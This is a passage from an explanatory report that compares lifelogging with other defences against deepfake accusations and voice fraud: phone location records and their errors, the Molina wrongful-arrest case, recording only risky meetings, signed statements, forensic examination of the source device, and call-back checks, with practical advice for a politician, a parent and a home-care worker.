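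A careful lifelogger could combine most of these designs, but this would cost more and give several more people a chance to make a mistake. Even then, people might not believe the result. Cheng considers polarisation a greater threat to the courts than deepfakes, because people who share no trusted sources cannot settle what happened. The councillor's supporters might trust a well-known escrow service that opponents regard as corrupt. Choosing keyholders whom different sides trust might therefore help, and one share could even go to a lawyer from the rival party. That lawyer could not open the archive alone, and their testimony that the councillor had not tampered with it would be unusually persuasive.

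## Would a smaller record protect as well?

A councillor who kept far less footage would need fewer keyholders and would have less that a search warrant could reach. Some threats can be countered without footage. Phones, banks and other people's cameras already record part of most days, and a camera that runs only at risky meetings can cover some of the rest.

### Records that already exist

On the evening of the supposed bribe, the councillor's phone was probably in contact with nearby masts, a shop may have logged a card payment, and a neighbour's doorbell camera may have filmed the councillor coming home. Outsiders hold most of these records, as HBO held the footage of Juan Catalan, so the accuser would struggle to argue that the councillor forged them. The records also make up for poor memory. Neuroscience News' *Faulty Memories of Our Past Whereabouts* reports that 51 volunteers tracked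 for a month were wrong roughly 36 percent of the time about where they had been.

None of these records captures a conversation, and most track an object rather than its owner. A bank statement shows that somebody used a card, and an office entry log shows that somebody swiped a badge. Another person's photograph can show the councillor's face, but its date depends on a clock that may be wrong.

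A phone's reported position can be wrong by a few metres or by several kilometres, depending on the signals it uses. *Inside the black box* (Mombelli and Souvignet, 2026) gives typical errors of 5 to 10 metres for satellite positioning under open sky, up to tens of metres for Wi-Fi, and 20 to 200 metres for mobile masts in dense cities. In the countryside, positions from masts can be wrong by kilometres.

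Ryser, Spichiger and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2024), in *Geotagging accuracy in smartphone photography*, measured larger errors. In 2019 and 2020 they took photographs at 29 places in the Swiss canton of Neuchâtel and checked the coordinates that two phones stored with them. The median error was 42 metres for the phone with satellite positioning and 430 metres for the phone with only a mobile network. The worst errors were about 11 and 27 kilometres. Only 348 of the 497 photographs yielded a location. The phones were a 2017 model and some of the terrain was mountainous, so a new phone in a city should do better.

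An error of 430 metres hardly matters if the hotel in the bribery video is ten kilometres from the councillor's home, but it makes the record useless if the hotel is round the corner. The time attached to a position can also be wrong. Mombelli and Souvignet examined Android's location software and found that when an app asks for only an approximate position, the software may return one that expired up to ten minutes earlier and stamp it with the current time.

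Location histories also miss many visits. Parady, Suzuki and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of using Google Maps Location History data*, had students in Tokyo and Hiroshima each carry two Android phones and two iPhones while following set schedules in December 2020. Across all the phones, Google's history correctly recorded only 36 percent of visits, where a correct record had to be within 50 metres of the right place and cover at least 80 percent of the visit's length. Android phones did much better than iPhones. A history that shows no visit to the hotel is therefore poor evidence that the councillor never went there.

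The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia found in *United States v. Chatrie* (2022) that Google drew a circle around each estimated position and aimed for only about 68 percent of users to be inside it. *Structuring the Evaluation of Location* (Casey et al., 2020) describes a New York homicide case in which the judge excluded Google location data because prosecutors had not shown that the relevant scientists generally accepted the method.

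Google later moved this history to users' phones, which protects their privacy but makes the history less useful as an alibi. Users can edit or delete their timeline, so an accuser can now attack it much as they would a lifelog. The feature is also off by default. According to Government Technology's *Did Google Maps Accidentally Delete Users’ Historical Location Data?*, Google accidentally erased the histories on many devices, and only users who had turned on a backup could hope to recover them.

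### The wrong man in Avondale

Just after midnight on 14 March 2018, someone in a white Honda shot and killed Joseph Knight outside his apartment in Avondale, Arizona. Google data placed a device logged into Jorge Molina's account near the scene, and Molina owned a white Honda. Nine months later police arrested him and told him they knew "one hundred percent, without a doubt" that his phone had been there.

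Phoenix New Times' *Avondale Man Sues After Google Data Leads to Wrongful Arrest for Murder* reports that Molina's stepfather often drove the Honda and had been using one of Molina's old phones, which was still logged into Molina's accounts. According to Molina's lawsuit, police already had reason to doubt the data because, on another date, it had placed him at a retirement community while his debit card recorded a purchase at a Walmart across town.

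Other incidental records helped to clear Molina. Text messages and Uber receipts showed that he had been out with friends, and that a car came to his home at 12:08 a.m. to collect one of them. She said goodbye to him at about 12:11. The gunman shot Knight two miles away at 12:12, so Molina would have had to average about 120 miles an hour to get there. The receipt recorded her journey, not his, so he still needed her to confirm that he was at home. He spent six days in jail and lost his job, although prosecutors never charged him.

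If the councillor's phone, a card payment and a neighbour's camera all agree, a single borrowed phone cannot explain the match.

### Recording only the risky encounters

The councillor could instead record every meeting with a property developer and nothing else. Two hours of such meetings a week would produce 104 hours of recordings a year, compared with 5,840 from a camera that runs sixteen hours a day. The councillor can give notice at the start of each meeting, which avoids most of the trouble with consent. A fixed rule also makes gaps easier to explain, but a missing recording of a developer meeting would look worse than it would without the rule.

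The best-known app for this kind of recording is eyeWitness to Atrocities, which the International Bar Association launched in 2015 for people documenting war crimes. The Android app attaches the time, coordinates and device details to each photograph, video or sound recording. *Mass atrocities?* reports that users cannot alter this information or edit the images. They must upload a recording to the project's server before sharing it, which creates a master copy for comparison with later versions.

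In September 2018 a military court in eastern Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity. WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo* reports that both received life sentences. The trial was the first in which any court admitted photographs taken with the app, according to Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes*. The footage documented a visit by lawyers to a mass grave. *Mass atrocities?* appeared before the full written judgment was available, so it could not report how much the footage had contributed to the convictions.

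The trial is good evidence that a court will admit such recordings, but weaker evidence that they can protect an innocent person. The lawyers chose a site and photographed what was there, whereas the councillor wants to prove that a meeting never happened. If the bribery video shows a secret meeting at a hotel, recordings of the official meetings will not refute it.

The councillor would also need an app whose makers will support it in a dispute. Lawyers who worked on the Congolese case warn in Just Security that the other side may ask how the software works, and that failing to explain it can make the evidence inadmissible. The eyeWitness project exists to document atrocities, not council business, and the International Bar Association's *Technology meets justice* (2025) notes that it has a staff of five in London.

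### Signing public statements

A politician can sign announcements so that viewers can recognise the genuine ones. Signed camera files are one way to do this, but they depend on whoever is filming. *WordSig* (Critch, 2022) proposes displaying the signature in the scene, where any camera can film it. The speaker's phone shows a new QR code every two seconds, containing the words just spoken and a digital signature on the words before them. A viewer's app checks the codes against the spoken words and the speaker's public key.

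The published algorithm seems to need a repair, because each signature covers only one short piece of text, without a date or a link to the previous piece. A forger could rearrange signed pieces of a long speech and draw new codes to match. Signing each piece together with the date and the previous signature would prevent this. Critch also warns that the system protects only words. If a police chief points at someone and says "This man is not a fugitive", a forger can replace the man.

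Critch acknowledges that signing cannot rebut a video that appears to show misconduct, because nobody expects a person taking a bribe to hold up a signed code. Signing could help viewers distrust an important announcement that has no signature. But that distrust could also help a dishonest politician disown a genuine remark made at a private dinner, on the grounds that it was unsigned.

### Examining the source device

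Sometimes the best evidence is on the accuser's phone. If someone says they recorded a threat on a particular device, an examiner can check whether the original file is there, whether it is in the format the phone's recorder produces, and whether editing software was used around that time.

Ryan, in *'Deepfake' audio evidence used in UK court to discredit Dubai dad*, describes a British custody case in which a mother produced a recording of the father making violent threats. His lawyers obtained the original audio file, studied its metadata, and established that someone had edited the recording after the phone call and which parts they had changed. The court reportedly dismissed it as fake. The father was able to challenge the recording without a lifelog, though he was fortunate to get the original file.

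Law Gazette advises lawyers to ask for original electronic files instead of printouts or screenshots. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Deepfakes, falsified evidence and family law* adds that they should work only from a copy, because even opening the original can change its metadata.

The method fails when the accuser has destroyed the phone or posted the video anonymously. Examiners can also mistake an ordinary fault for forgery. Ryser and colleagues found that their phones sometimes stored identical coordinates for pictures taken in different places, so a wrong location does not prove that somebody tampered with the photograph.

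### Checks that need no recording

A company can stop most cloned-voice payment fraud by ringing back to check the request. The employee hangs up, finds the finance director's number in the company's own directory, rings it and repeats the payment details. A second employee approves large transfers. The quality of the fake then doesn't matter unless the thief has also taken over the director's number. Thieves rely on urgency and rank, so the company must make clear that nobody, including the director, can waive the rule.

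Courts can also get documents directly from their source. The Transparency Project describes a family case in which someone had digitally altered a drug test. The judge said that testing agencies should in future send their reports straight to the court.

### Which option suits which threat?

In the table, "good" means an option can often defeat the threat by itself. "Some" means it helps only in certain cases or after the harm is done, and "none" means it does little or nothing.

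| Threat | Full lifelog | Existing records | Recording risky encounters | Signed statements | Examining the source device | Ringing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated fake in court | Good | Some | Some | None | Good | None |
| Undated fake online | Some | None | Some | Some | Some | None |
| Sexual deepfake | None | None | None | None | Some | None |
| Voice fraud | Some | Some | Some | None | None | Good |
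| Genuine recording called fake | Good | Some | Good | Some | Good | None |

A continuous lifelog can directly contradict a fake that claims a specific date. Examining the source device can also expose the forgery, and a judge can order the accuser to produce that device. Existing records may work as well as a lifelog, but they are often missing or too imprecise. Recording only risky encounters helps if the forger altered one of those encounters, but not if the forger invented a different one. Signed announcements and call-backs do not show where anyone was.

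Even a full archive is weak evidence against an undated fake, and existing records are weaker still because location histories miss many visits. A recording of the real encounter helps if the fake is an altered version of it, and signing official announcements helps if the fake imitates one. An examiner can do little until someone traces the device, as police did in the Pikesville case. Few people will ring the victim to check a video before sharing it.

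Alibis, signatures and call-backs cannot undo the harm of a sexual deepfake, because it harms the victim even if nobody believes it is real. Examining a suspect's phone may at least identify who made it.

Calling the supposed caller back can stop voice fraud before any money is sent. A lifelog or a recording of the call helps only afterwards, as do the phone and bank records investigators can use to trace the thief. Signed speeches do not protect private calls, and the victim of a live call usually has no source device to examine.

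Someone whose genuine recording is called fake can hand over the phone that made it, or show the hours around it from a lifelog. Verified-capture apps are designed for this problem. Existing records may also confirm that the speaker and the person who recorded them were both in the building. A signature stops a speaker from disowning a speech they signed, but it doesn't help when the recording is of a threat they never signed. Phoning the speaker to check would only produce another denial.

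### A politician, a parent and a care worker

Signed announcements and recordings of developer meetings suit the councillor best. Forgers are likely to imitate a politician's public statements or alter real meetings, and people who come to ask for planning permission can reasonably accept being recorded. The councillor would have to rely on the phone, the neighbour's camera and the husband to counter the hotel video. Alibi witnesses in *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* gave weaker written support after hearing of incriminating evidence, though their spoken support held up. The husband should therefore write down what he remembers before he watches the video.

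This protects less than signed kitchen footage would. A politician who expects a fake in the last weeks of a campaign might reasonably record continuously until polling day and then stop.

A parent in a custody dispute should first seek the original recording from the other parent's device. Both parents are already before the court, so it can order the other parent to produce the recording, which an anonymous poster would never hand over. If the other parent claims to have lost the phone, the judge can take that into account. The parent should also keep their own messages and call logs unaltered. Hiring an expert to examine one file costs money, but it exposes far less of the family's life than handing over months of recorded evenings.

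The home-care worker helps an elderly client wash and dress, and fears that a relative will accuse her of theft or rough handling. A body camera would film the client undressed, and some clients cannot meaningfully agree to that. Routine records suit her better, if her agency keeps them carefully. For personal care at home, Medicaid in the United States already requires electronic records of who provided the care, where, and when each visit began and ended.

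Her own phone would be a poor substitute if several clients live in the same block. *Toward Structural Health Monitoring with the MyShake Smartphone Network* cites a test in which a quarter of phone positions were more than 11.4 metres too high or too low, an error of three or four storeys.

Visit records would refute a fake set on a day when she was not there, but not one set during a visit. In that case, she should ask the agency to demand the original file from the relative's camera. If she handles the client's money, a second person can count it with her and sign a receipt. If one relative starts making threats, she could openly record her conversations with that person.

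Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, warns in Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026) that people who cannot afford cameras with provenance technology may have their genuine evidence doubted. A low-paid worker would be at less of a disadvantage if the agency paid for the records. But the agency may prefer blaming her to losing a client, so she should get her own copy of each record at the end of the visit.
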